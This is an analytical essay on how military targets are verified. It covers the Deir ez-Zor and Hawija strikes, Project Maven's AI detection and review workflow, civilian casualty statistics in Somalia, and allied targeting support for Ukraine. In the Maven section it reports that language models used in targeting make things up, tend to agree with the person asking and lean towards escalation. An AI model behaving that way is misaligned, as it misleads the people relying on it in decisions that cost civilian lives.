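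CENTCOM maintained that the target had gone through "a thorough assessment, review and validation process" and called the misidentification reasonable given the "compressed timeline" of a dynamic strike. The timeline was short by the standards of deliberate targeting, but the coalition had been watching for at least a day, which was long enough to compare two maps or ask the analyst why the tank mattered.

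### The telephone calls with Russia

Before the attack, the CAOC telephoned the Russian military on a hotline that the two countries used to keep their aircraft apart. It had never before called to announce a strike in advance. The American caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the Deir ez-Zor airfield, but it was nine kilometres south of the city. Air Force Times puts the two locations three kilometres apart. Coe thought the Russians might have warned the coalition before the first bomb if they had known the correct location.

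The call was meant to keep aircraft out of each other's way, but it could have been the best check of the target's identity. Russian officers had their own information about where Syrian troops were, independent of what coalition analysts had concluded from a drone's video. Because the coordinates given in the call were wrong, it could not serve as this check, and the lack of a Russian objection was no reason for anyone in Qatar to feel reassured about the actual target.

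After the bombing began, Russian officers called back to say it was hitting Syrian forces. They wanted to speak to their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base, and wouldn't give the message to the colonel who had answered. The warning took 27 minutes to get through, and 15 of the 37 individual strikes took place in that time. The coalition then stopped immediately. Coe said the bombing would have continued without the warning.

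Air Forces Central Command took no disciplinary action. Coe found that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement of every nation involved. This finding offers limited reassurance because the officers relied on the intelligence description of the camp when they applied those rules.

### Hawija: the right building and the wrong forecast

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s attacked two sheds in an industrial zone in Hawija, where the Islamic State was building armoured vehicles for suicide bombings. The bombs set off a far larger explosion. The American investigators' summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 destroyed buildings and another 127 with severe damage ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties and a "VBIED" is a vehicle bomb). The investigators found civilian deaths probable but considered the attack lawful.

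The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike. The government then appointed an independent inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), usually called the Sorgdrager commission after its chair, Winnie Sorgdrager. It found that at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch peace organisation PAX gives a figure of at least 85 in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

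This was a deliberate strike, and a coalition working group and two boards reviewed the target before its final approval. The Sorgdrager commission cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that CENTCOM's validation requirements for planned targets were extremely strict in this period. The planners still forecast zero civilian deaths.

The forecast went wrong in two ways. First, the commission mainly concluded that the intelligence services hadn't noticed the large quantity of explosives in the sheds. Second, a collateral damage estimate that covers only the effects of the bombs will be far too low if the target itself explodes. It's a little surprising that this wasn't a more prominent concern, since a car-bomb factory would be expected to contain explosives. Once the target had been correctly identified, there was reason to suspect that the estimate might be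 too low, even if nobody knew how much was inside.

The planners also misjudged who was nearby. People lived and worked in the industrial zone, and displaced families had added to its population. The commission concluded that both the American and Dutch militaries should have known this.

Dutch officers took one precaution, moving the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight. The commission considered this careful. The later hour would have reduced the number of people at work or on the streets, but it couldn't protect families sleeping in the zone.

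The American commander knew that the intelligence was limited and that a residential district was nearby, and the commission found that he had knowingly taken a risk. Car bombs from such factories were killing many people in Iraq, and he gave great weight to stopping them. Someone else with the same file might have weighed the risks differently.

Documents that Airwars obtained from the Dutch authorities show that the Dutch red card holder, who had the power to refuse the strike, knew beforehand that the damage could exceed the estimate. That doesn't mean the holder knew an explosion would flatten much of the district.

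### What the Dutch red card holder could see

The red card holder in Qatar had to judge whether a strike by Dutch aircraft would comply with international humanitarian law and the Dutch rules of engagement. That required knowing what the target was and who was near it, but the Netherlands had almost no information of its own about either. Its military intelligence service, the MIVD, had no independent position in Iraq until the end of 2015.

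Most of the intelligence came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The CAOC had one intelligence cell open to the wider coalition, another for the Five Eyes, and a third for Americans only. In an addendum to its report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes an October 2014 email from a Dutch officer in Qatar who was handling the approval of a strike. He wrote that he had to take the collateral damage estimate on trust, as he wasn't permitted to see the calculations.

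The restrictions had loosened a little by the spring of 2015, shortly before Hawija. When the Americans were preparing a strike that Dutch aircraft might carry out, Dutch officers could sometimes literally look over an American colleague's shoulder, and they could see the original images instead of deliberately blurred versions. One red card holder told the Sorgdrager commission that the Americans occasionally suggested reading something in a corner, and that you could sometimes tell from people's faces what they thought.

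They also received "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report without revealing its sources or methods. An allied officer can use a tearline to judge whether the American analysts' conclusion would justify a strike, but can't check whether the conclusion is correct without seeing the evidence behind it.

The Dutch representative at CENTCOM, who attended the board that approved targets, described a working agreement that he would not question or criticise the intelligence he saw. "Intel was intel and we trusted each other," he told the commission (in Dutch). He also recalled a rule that each target needed at least three separate intelligence sources. The rule is sensible, but someone who can't see the sources can't tell whether they are separate, because three reports might all come from the same informant.

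The Netherlands was partly responsible for its own weak position. American generals expected partners to send their own lawyers and intelligence specialists. The Dutch sent a red card holder and a liaison officer to help, but no MIVD analyst to assess the targeting intelligence. They didn't send a lawyer either, although their detachment in Jordan had one. They also turned down two planning posts at the CAOC because a Dutch officer wouldn't have had access to all the information.

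In October 2014 the MIVD had warned the head of the armed forces that the Dutch staff had no insight into the underlying data. It set out five options, from leaving things as they were to sending enough specialists to help nominate and validate targets. Strengthening the Dutch intelligence position would have required dozens more full-time staff, a few million euros, and nine months to a year to get people into place. But the government had already told parliament how many troops it would send, and the MIVD couldn't spare people without weakening other missions. An MIVD officer joined the coalition's targeting work only in mid-2016, a year after Hawija.

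The Netherlands, like its larger ally, withheld information. In December 2014 a Dutch liaison officer complained that the country had shared no intelligence with the coalition and that its partners were waiting for some.

Dutch officers depended on the Americans after the strike as well. The US finished its inquiry into Hawija in September 2015, but the Dutch defence ministry received it only in January 2016, after pressing for it for a long time. The ministry also had its own footage, which an F-16 pilot had taken the morning after the strike, but its officials failed to use it. In 2022 the ministry told the commission that the footage had been overwritten because it contained nothing new. The footage turned up at a Dutch air base in March 2025, and the commission saw that the whole industrial zone and part of the neighbouring residential district were gone.

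### Refusals and conditions

National caveats are limits a government places on what its forces may do. Each country in the coalition kept its own rules of engagement, and its red card holder applied them to the strikes the country was asked to carry out. An ally could accept a strike, refuse it, or ask for changes, as the Dutch did when they delayed the Hawija attack until midnight.

Airwars learned that at least one other ally had declined to carry out the Hawija strike because of the available intelligence. This is strong evidence that the red card gave countries a real power to refuse American proposals. But Dutch aircraft carried out the attack, so the refusal didn't protect the people on the ground.

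An ally's refusal to carry out a strike would protect civilians better if the next ally asked knew the reasons for it. If the second ally knew that the first had found the intelligence inadequate, it would have grounds to demand more information, even without any intelligence of its own. Otherwise, it would start again with the same incomplete file.

Aircraft markings also don't always show which countries share responsibility for a strike. On 30 March 2017, a coalition aircraft attacked what staff believed was an Islamic State unit in Mosul. No Australian aircraft took part, but Australian personnel had helped to approve the strike, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

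### Does another country's approval make a strike safer?

The case for multinational approval is that different people notice different things. A red card holder is outside the team that developed the target and answers to a different government, so they should find it easier to refuse than a junior officer in the same chain of command would. At Hawija, one ally refused and another changed the timing.

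But aircraft from four countries took part in the Deir ez-Zor strike, and two of the United States' three allies there, Britain and Australia, belonged to the Five Eyes. Their better access to American intelligence didn't prevent the error. If all the participants relied on the same interpretation of the same video, this was another error caused by a shared source.

The Dutch strike record is not enough to support a more favourable view. Hawija was exceptional in the number of people it killed, and the Dutch government reports that its F-16s flew about 3,000 missions in the campaign and used weapons more than 2,100 times. But these figures don't show how many errors got through, or how many the red card holders caught, because they leave out the strikes that the officers turned down. According to Oakford, by late 2016 Britain, Denmark and Australia had carried out more than 1,800 strikes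 between them and claimed not to have killed or injured a single civilian. Such a claim depends heavily on how hard anyone has looked for casualties.

Another Dutch strike shows how an approved target can go out of date. American staff had gathered intelligence that a building housed Islamic State members and their families, and had estimated the likely harm to civilians. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that seven weeks passed between that estimate and the attack. By then the Islamic State members appeared to have left, and two families were moving out to escape bombing nearby. Nobody in the building survived. The Dutch were again relying on American intelligence, but they most needed a recent look at the building, which better access to the original file wouldn't have provided.

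A Dutch intelligence officer in Qatar might not have prevented the Hawija strike. The deputy head of the Dutch armed forces was sceptical that a small country could ever have enough intelligence of its own in such a conflict. "You don't know what you don't know," he told the commission. The MIVD could not have independently measured the explosives in the sheds in June 2015, and the Americans had missed them too.

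This objection is right about collecting intelligence, but less convincing about reviewing it. An experienced analyst could have asked what the estimate assumed about explosives and who lived in the industrial zone. If the Americans had no good answer, or wouldn't give one, the Netherlands could have refused the strike because too little was known about it, even without knowing more than the Americans did. But refusing would have required a government willing to accept friction with its ally, and the Dutch working agreement, under which officers didn't question one another's intelligence, favored avoiding such friction.

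Independent sources matter more for a misidentification like the one at Deir ez-Zor. The analysts there had an explanation for the tank, but it was wrong. They would probably have reassured a reviewer who only questioned them, but a reviewer who knew where Syrian units were deployed could have corrected them.

### Dutch changes since the inquiry

The armed forces made one improvement before the Sorgdrager commission reported, setting up a targeting support cell at Volkel air base at the end of 2019. The commission describes a targeting cell as a team of specialists that helps nominate targets, validate intelligence and prepare target folders, checking compliance with the law and the rules of engagement throughout.

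In March 2025 the defence minister responded to the commission's report by apologising and committing to several improvements, according to Just Security. Of the gaps the commission found, the lack of a lawyer is probably the easiest to fix, but a lawyer would be unlikely to notice a hidden stock of explosives.

The intelligence gap is harder to close, and the commission didn't assume that the Netherlands had closed it. In its addendum of January 2026, it recommended assessing whether the MIVD now meets the higher standard that the service had asked for in 2014. At that standard, the MIVD would be able to analyse data itself, in addition to providing context and pointing out departures from the normal pattern, which it could do at the lower standard.

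## Project Maven: machine detections and human reviewers

At Deir ez-Zor and Hawija, people studied the imagery and proposed the targets. By then American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and in 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to have software review some of the footage. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Much of the public evidence about Maven comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's reporting and her 2026 book, *Project Maven*.

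People now use the name Maven for several kinds of software. The detection models are computer-vision programs that pick out objects such as vehicles in pictures. The Maven Smart System is a platform that displays those detections beside data from many other sources, on a shared map with built-in workflows. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later, and staff use them to question and summarize the platform's data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, carefully separates the three, which matters because a test of the detection models is not evidence about the other two. Google worked on the early models but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner.

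### From a sensor to a strike

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version of the platform in 2024, according to CSIS. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents. Detection models search the video and satellite pictures, and each object they pick out appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (Manson, Bloomberg, 2024) describes a demonstration that also had blue boxes around schools, hospitals and friendly forces, which nobody should hit. A yellow box marks only a "point of interest", which at this stage is an automated nomination.

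After that, a person can stop the nomination at four points. Operators can also switch off a model that is producing bad ones.

| Decision | What the person sees | What the person can reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to use a detection model | Its boxes across many images | The model, and every nomination it would have made |
| Whether the label is right | The picture, the box and label, and other sensors' data on the same spot | A wrong or doubtful label |
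| Whether to pursue the target | A map with the detection, friendly forces and blue boxes | A target that is unlawful, unimportant or too close to something protected |
| Which weapon to use | A ranked list of aircraft or launchers, with distance, fuel and time to strike | The suggested weapon, or any strike at all |
| Whether to approve the strike | A request that has come up through the workflow | The strike |

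Checking the label is the part of this review closest to vetting. An analyst can see at a glance that a box surrounds a rock and not a truck. But if the box surrounds a real building and the label reads "ammunition store", the analyst needs information that isn't in the image. The platform can help by showing other sensors' data on the same map, but only if the analyst has time to use it.

The approving officer is in a weaker position. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, Probasco (2024) explains how the platform carries a request from the analysts to the people who choose targets, then through the chain of command to the firing unit. An officer at the end of that chain may see only the confirmed label and have little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

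Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that Maven helped to find targets but not to verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end." She added that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." That is probably true when the system mistakes a rock for a truck, but it wasn't true of the camp at Deir ez-Zor, where analysts saw a tank that didn't fit and found an explanation for it.

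These steps can also run together. In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army rapid-deployment formation, tested an early version of the system at their base in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts how a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. Once they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This was harmless on a practice range, where the soldiers only had to decide whether the object was a tank. In a war, confirming that would not establish whose tank it was or who was standing next to it.

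### What each part can get wrong

A detection model can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one. The frequency of these errors depends heavily on whether the scene resembles the model's training images. *Project Maven* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book. In the Philippines, people were walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

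Soldiers have caught some of these problems. Probasco found that operators disabled algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling, and that developers improved one after soldiers reported that it did worse in changed weather. Disabling a bad model may prevent more errors than reviewing nominations one at a time, because it stops all the errors the model would have gone on to make. But someone has to track how many detections turn out to be wrong.

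The platform can mislead its users even when every detection is correct. If the blue boxes come from the no-strike list, they have the same gaps as the list. A map that combines many sources also makes it easy to forget that some of them may be old. The tools for choosing weapons have also had problems. Moore said that in exercises in late 2023, an AI system that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon "frequently fell short" of humans.

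The platform raises the old problem of what each ally may see. It can restrict data and change the screen according to a user's role and clearance, which Probasco credits with helping NATO members join an exercise in 2023. Palantir has also added a tool that uses language models to speed up decisions on what foreign partners may see. This could have helped the Dutch officers in Qatar who had to take collateral damage estimates on trust. But two allies looking at the same map may not realize that only one of them can open the evidence behind a yellow box.

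As Manson explained to Bateman, language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the targets. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. She also lists their known weaknesses: they make things up, they tend to agree with the person asking, and several studies have found that they lean towards escalation.

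Summaries of detections can also make a repeated error look like new evidence. Suppose a detection model has wrongly labelled the trucks outside a seed warehouse as military on 40 different days. A language model could summarize those detections accurately and still report a false pattern of regular military traffic. To a reviewer, this would look like fresh support for the original label, even though all 40 detections came from the same model making the same error. The mistake would also be harder to see because the reviewer would be reading a sentence instead of looking at a truck.

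Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions until 2026, when a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use put its place in the system in doubt. A replacement would need its own testing, because another company's model may fail in different ways.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise at the corps' headquarters, according to the Department of War. Participants practise finding and identifying potential targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones and assigning those to units. The exercises end with live fire at practice targets.

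Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team watched one exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors whom she doesn't name. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and she gives no measure for "performance", which could mean targets handled per hour, the time from detection to firing, or something else. The comparison also leaves out how many targets either group got wrong.

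Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the 2003 cell and that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) later attributed stronger versions of both claims to Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In these versions, the small team had exceeded the 2003 cell, and the system could already reach 1,000 decisions an hour.

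If 20 people did make 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one, and less if anyone took a break or a target needed two people. That is about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. A reviewer could easily dismiss a rock that the software had flagged in that time, but would have very little time to find out what a building is used for.

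GZERO Media (2026) reports, from an interview with Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Manson's book who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Both accounts give a fivefold gain from language models, so they may well come from the same estimate. Neither defines "process". A target could count as processed when it appears on a list, when a person has reviewed it, or when a commander has approved it, and the strain on reviewers would be very different in each case.

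In their 2016 rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected vetting batches of about 20 targets and gave the intelligence agencies ten working days to answer. A day's output of 5,000 would fill 250 such batches. Many of the 5,000 would presumably be dynamic targets, which skip that procedure, or objects already on file. Even so, if the number of analysts hasn't grown with the number of nominations, each nomination gets less attention.

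Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. This was the right thing to do if nearly all of the targets were sound, but he had little means of knowing whether they were.

### How accurate were the detections?

The most often quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's podcast of February 2024. Analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. Experts told Manson that Maven's accuracy could fall as low as 30 percent when there was snow or cloud in the picture or when it was searching for a new type of object. Airwars warns that accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

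These figures describe older detection models and predate the 2026 campaign against Iran by two years, so it is a mistake to present them as results from that campaign. A single percentage also doesn't show whether a model's errors were real tanks it missed or other objects it marked as tanks. Only the second kind of error sends a wrong nomination to a reviewer.

Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI for artillery, described to Air & Space Forces Magazine a test that is more useful here because it included human review. The software narrowed down the data, and analysts then vetted its findings. The software alone had a precision of 44 percent, people alone about 85 percent, and the two together more than 95 percent. Together they took around an hour to do work that had previously taken more than 320 minutes.

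Precision is the share of nominations that are correct, so these numbers allow a rough estimate of what share of the software's errors the analysts caught. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes, of which 44 are right and 56 wrong. If the analysts kept all 44 right ones, and 95 percent of the boxes they accepted were right, then they accepted only about two wrong ones and caught some 96 percent of the errors. This assumes that "95 percent" also measured precision. O'Callaghan's phrase "our capabilities to identify what to look for" might instead mean the share of real objects that the team found.

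The result makes sense because people tend to miss objects when they never look at the right part of an image, and software that searches the whole image can direct them there. The software also produces many false detections, which people are good at recognizing, provided the image shows enough to identify the object. The test therefore supports using human reviewers for objects like tanks. It is much weaker evidence for using them to judge what a building is used for when that is in doubt, or whether the people in a car are fighters.

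Detection models have probably improved a good deal since 2024, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published results showing by how much. It has also sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems and its assessment of the risk to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York. Manson has argued for publishing cases in which an algorithm proved reliable or unreliable, along with the military's decisions about when not to rely on one.

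### The vehicle near Barisha

One such case, from October 2019, became public only in 2026. American special forces had raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at night near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, reports that while most American surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

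The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

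If Barakat's account is right, this was a misidentification, but the detection model probably did not make it. The software correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test for the model would have counted Barisha as a success. Someone then had to judge whether the people inside were a threat to the raid, and that judgement was wrong.

The software still contributed to the outcome. Human observers had missed the vehicle, so without Maven it might have driven on, although a helicopter crew could also have noticed and attacked it. A reviewer who checked only the label would have confirmed that label. A better detector gives a commander more objects to judge, in this case during a night raid, without supplying the information needed to judge them.

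### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether Maven made errors more or less common. Shabibi therefore also investigated Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab with drone strikes and raids. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

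Airwars had records of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, and the investigation compared the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts from which the deaths per strike below are calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
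| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes, and 19 from the higher toll per strike.

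The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would still occur roughly a quarter of the time.

A larger problem is that the rules changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty before a strike. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Vetting between government agencies also decreased. The 2026 investigation acknowledges these changes and names others, including approval by lower-ranking officers and greater use of private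 contractors.

Any of these could raise both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong. Their timing makes the comparison less reliable, because the "before" period includes about 15 months under the stricter rules and about nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser rules. Even if Maven had made no difference, one would expect more strikes and more civilian deaths in the "after" period.

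Much of the increase in strikes appears to have come before the software was in use, based on the military's own counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that US Africa Command carried out 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Maven was in use for at most the last month of 2017, so strikes rose by about a third in its first full year. The command attributed the growing number of strikes to Somali forces, who had become more capable and were gathering more information for developing targets.

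The death counts are also uncertain. *US Forces in Somalia*, in Airwars' archive, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007. The investigation's two minimums add up to 104 for only four years, which is more than the archive's minimum for almost 19 years. The investigation therefore seems to have included reports that the archive's estimate leaves out. This needn't bias the comparison if the investigation treated both periods alike, but the totals are less certain than the word "minimum" implies.

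Airwars could improve the comparison using its existing records by leaving out the months before March 2017, so that it compares only strikes under the looser rules. That would leave few strikes in the "before" group, and it still wouldn't show which later strikes involved Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and according to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

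Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That's fair for Somalia, but the same figures are also poor evidence that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous. It's more plausible that the software helped the military carry out more strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. Civilian deaths could then rise even if each nomination were as reliable as before.

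### The case for fewer errors

Maven's supporters argue that it should protect civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, gave a more specific reason in an interview quoted by CSIS, saying that before Maven, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could spend far longer working out what a target is.

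The coalition's record in Syria gives this argument some support. Before the Deir ez-Zor strike, the contradictory map and the chat message about the tank apparently never reached the people who made the decision. A platform that put both on one screen would have made them much harder to overlook. O'Callaghan's test also suggests that people using the software can be more accurate than people without it.

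However, Cukor's argument depends on whether commanders use the time saved to examine each target for longer or to examine more targets. Nearly all the figures that the military and its partners advertise, such as 1,000 decisions an hour, are about examining more targets. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing and doesn't include an error rate from operations.

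Central Command may not have the records to produce one. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to narrow them down. One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

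When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been the source of the error that killed al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Central Command therefore could not say whether the software had nominated the target, which investigators would need to know for every target to calculate a catch rate. They would also need to know which of the software's nominations reviewers rejected and which of the rest turned out to be wrong.

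## Ukraine: one ally checks, another fires

The United States bombed many of the targets it helped approve in Iraq and Syria, but in Ukraine it has reviewed intelligence for strikes that only Ukrainian forces carry out. From the spring of 2022, American and allied officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, studied Russian positions and sent locations to the Ukrainian military, which decided whether to fire. The officers had the evidence for these targets, but the soldiers who fired on them often had little more than coordinates.

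Much of the public account comes from "The Partnership", Adam Entous's investigation for the New York Times, published in March 2025. Ten days later Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who had commanded Ukraine's forces until February 2024, confirmed that the Wiesbaden headquarters existed and called it a "secret weapon" for planning operations, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zaluzhnyi reveals details of Wiesbaden HQ in Ukraine's war effort* (2025). *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a peer-reviewed monograph for the US Army War College, is the fullest scholarly account, but it takes most of its detail about Wiesbaden from Entous, so on many points the two are effectively one source. Press reports from early 2023 on Ukraine's rocket strikes are better corroboration, because they predate Entous's investigation by two years and quote officials on both sides.

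### From a location to a rocket

In February 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 people to Wiesbaden from the headquarters of the 18th Airborne Corps, which had spent two years trying out Maven in its exercises. They set up an operation with allied and Ukrainian officers called Task Force Dragon. The Spectator's *America’s involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed* describes a Polish general as deputy commander, a British general in charge of logistics, and a team of 20 Ukrainian intelligence officers, planners and communicators. Every morning the Ukrainians and Americans reviewed Russian weapons and ground forces and picked the most valuable targets.

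Some locations came from the allies, whose analysts found Russian positions in satellite pictures or intercepted communications, ranked them, and sent them to Ukraine over a secure system. Jones writes that each message contained only the coordinates and a priority level. The task force withheld its sources and methods to keep them from Russia. It tried the procedure in May 2022 on a single stationary target, then on several targets in one battle, and both the task force and the Ukrainians got faster with practice.

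The Ukrainians proposed other target locations themselves, especially for HIMARS, the truck-mounted rocket launcher that the United States supplied. Ukrinform's *Before Ukraine fires HIMARS, Pentagon confirms targets* describes the steps, citing the Washington Post. Ukrainian troops chose targets and told their senior commanders, who forwarded the request to American staff at a base in Europe. The Americans verified the coordinates and sent them back. The Ukrainians didn't fire without confirmed coordinates. With weapons from other countries, they usually chose targets by themselves.

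Software helped the allies combine and share this information. The United States used Maven to share targeting information with Ukraine near the start of the war, according to an interview with Katrina Manson on Texas Public Radio (2026). Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* quotes an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that a military partner had taken Maven technology to Europe to monitor "the Ukraine crisis". *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, a 2022 Washington Post column, describes Ukraine's NATO partners running Palantir's platform at a command post outside the country while Ukrainians used it in Kyiv. None of these accounts gives the share of locations that software first nominated, so Ukraine's successes with HIMARS are poor evidence of how well the detection models worked.

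It's also unclear how much the reviewers checked. Jones writes that the officers in Wiesbaden were "vetting and sharing coordinates", reviewing Ukrainian target lists, and advising on where to put the launchers and when to fire. Ukrinform says the purpose was accuracy and saving scarce ammunition. Both goals depend mainly on the target's location, which is only half of positive identification.

### Why they said "points of interest"

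American officials avoided the word "target" to lower the risk that Russia would treat the United States as a party to the war and retaliate against NATO countries. They called a Russian position on the ground a "point of interest" and an airborne threat a "track of interest". Jones calls this "linguistic gymnastics" and thinks it gave Washington plausible deniability.

In 2023, the Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, said that the Ukrainians found and prioritized the targets and decided which to engage. He said the United States neither approved targets nor took part in selecting them.

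The first half of that denial is narrowly true, because nobody in Wiesbaden could order a Ukrainian battery to fire. The second half is hard to reconcile with the joint sessions every morning. As long as Ukraine wouldn't launch a HIMARS rocket without American coordinates, withholding them had much the same effect as refusing to approve a strike.

The euphemism may also have disadvantaged the people receiving the locations, because a Ukrainian officer given coordinates and a priority level couldn't tell from the name "point of interest" how much checking had gone into them. A place on NATO's joint target list means that a board has validated the target, but calling a location a "point of interest" doesn't. In the Maven demonstration, the term meant an unreviewed detection, and Manson reports that US Central Command now uses AI tools to generate "points of interest" in the war with Iran. The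 same phrase can therefore refer to a raw detection or to a position that several analysts have spent a morning on. There is no public evidence that Wiesbaden passed unreviewed detections to Ukraine.

### What the Americans refused to share

In the first weeks of the war, US government lawyers limited the targeting information Ukraine could receive. Washington loosened the rules in April 2022 to cover Russian forces in the Donbas region and Crimea. It still refused to help with targets on Russian territory, and the White House barred staff from sharing the locations of the most senior Russian leaders, such as the chief of the armed forces. Ukraine had to rely on its own intelligence to attack either.

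The rules kept loosening, and by 2024 the CIA could request exceptions, called "variances", for strikes inside Russia. In September that year its officers told Ukraine about the contents and weak points of a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the border. They also calculated how many drones the attack would need and plotted the drones' routes. Entous reported that in the campaign against Crimea, American and British officers oversaw nearly every part of each strike, from the coordinates to the missiles' flight paths.

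For these sensitive strikes, the division between the reviewer and the firer had almost disappeared. That should have reduced misunderstandings about who had checked what, but it would also have made the check less independent, because the people reviewing the target had helped plan the attack on it.

All these limits were meant to prevent a wider war. A rule against striking inside Russia blocks a strike on a depot there whether or not the depot was correctly identified, so it doesn't verify the target's identity.

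A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Ukraine aborted strikes when Washington wouldn't share coordinates. This gave Washington a veto over individual strikes. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kyiv requests coordinates from US military to launch HIMARS strikes* (2023) reports that, according to the official, Ukraine worked this way partly to persuade Washington to keep supplying long-range weapons.

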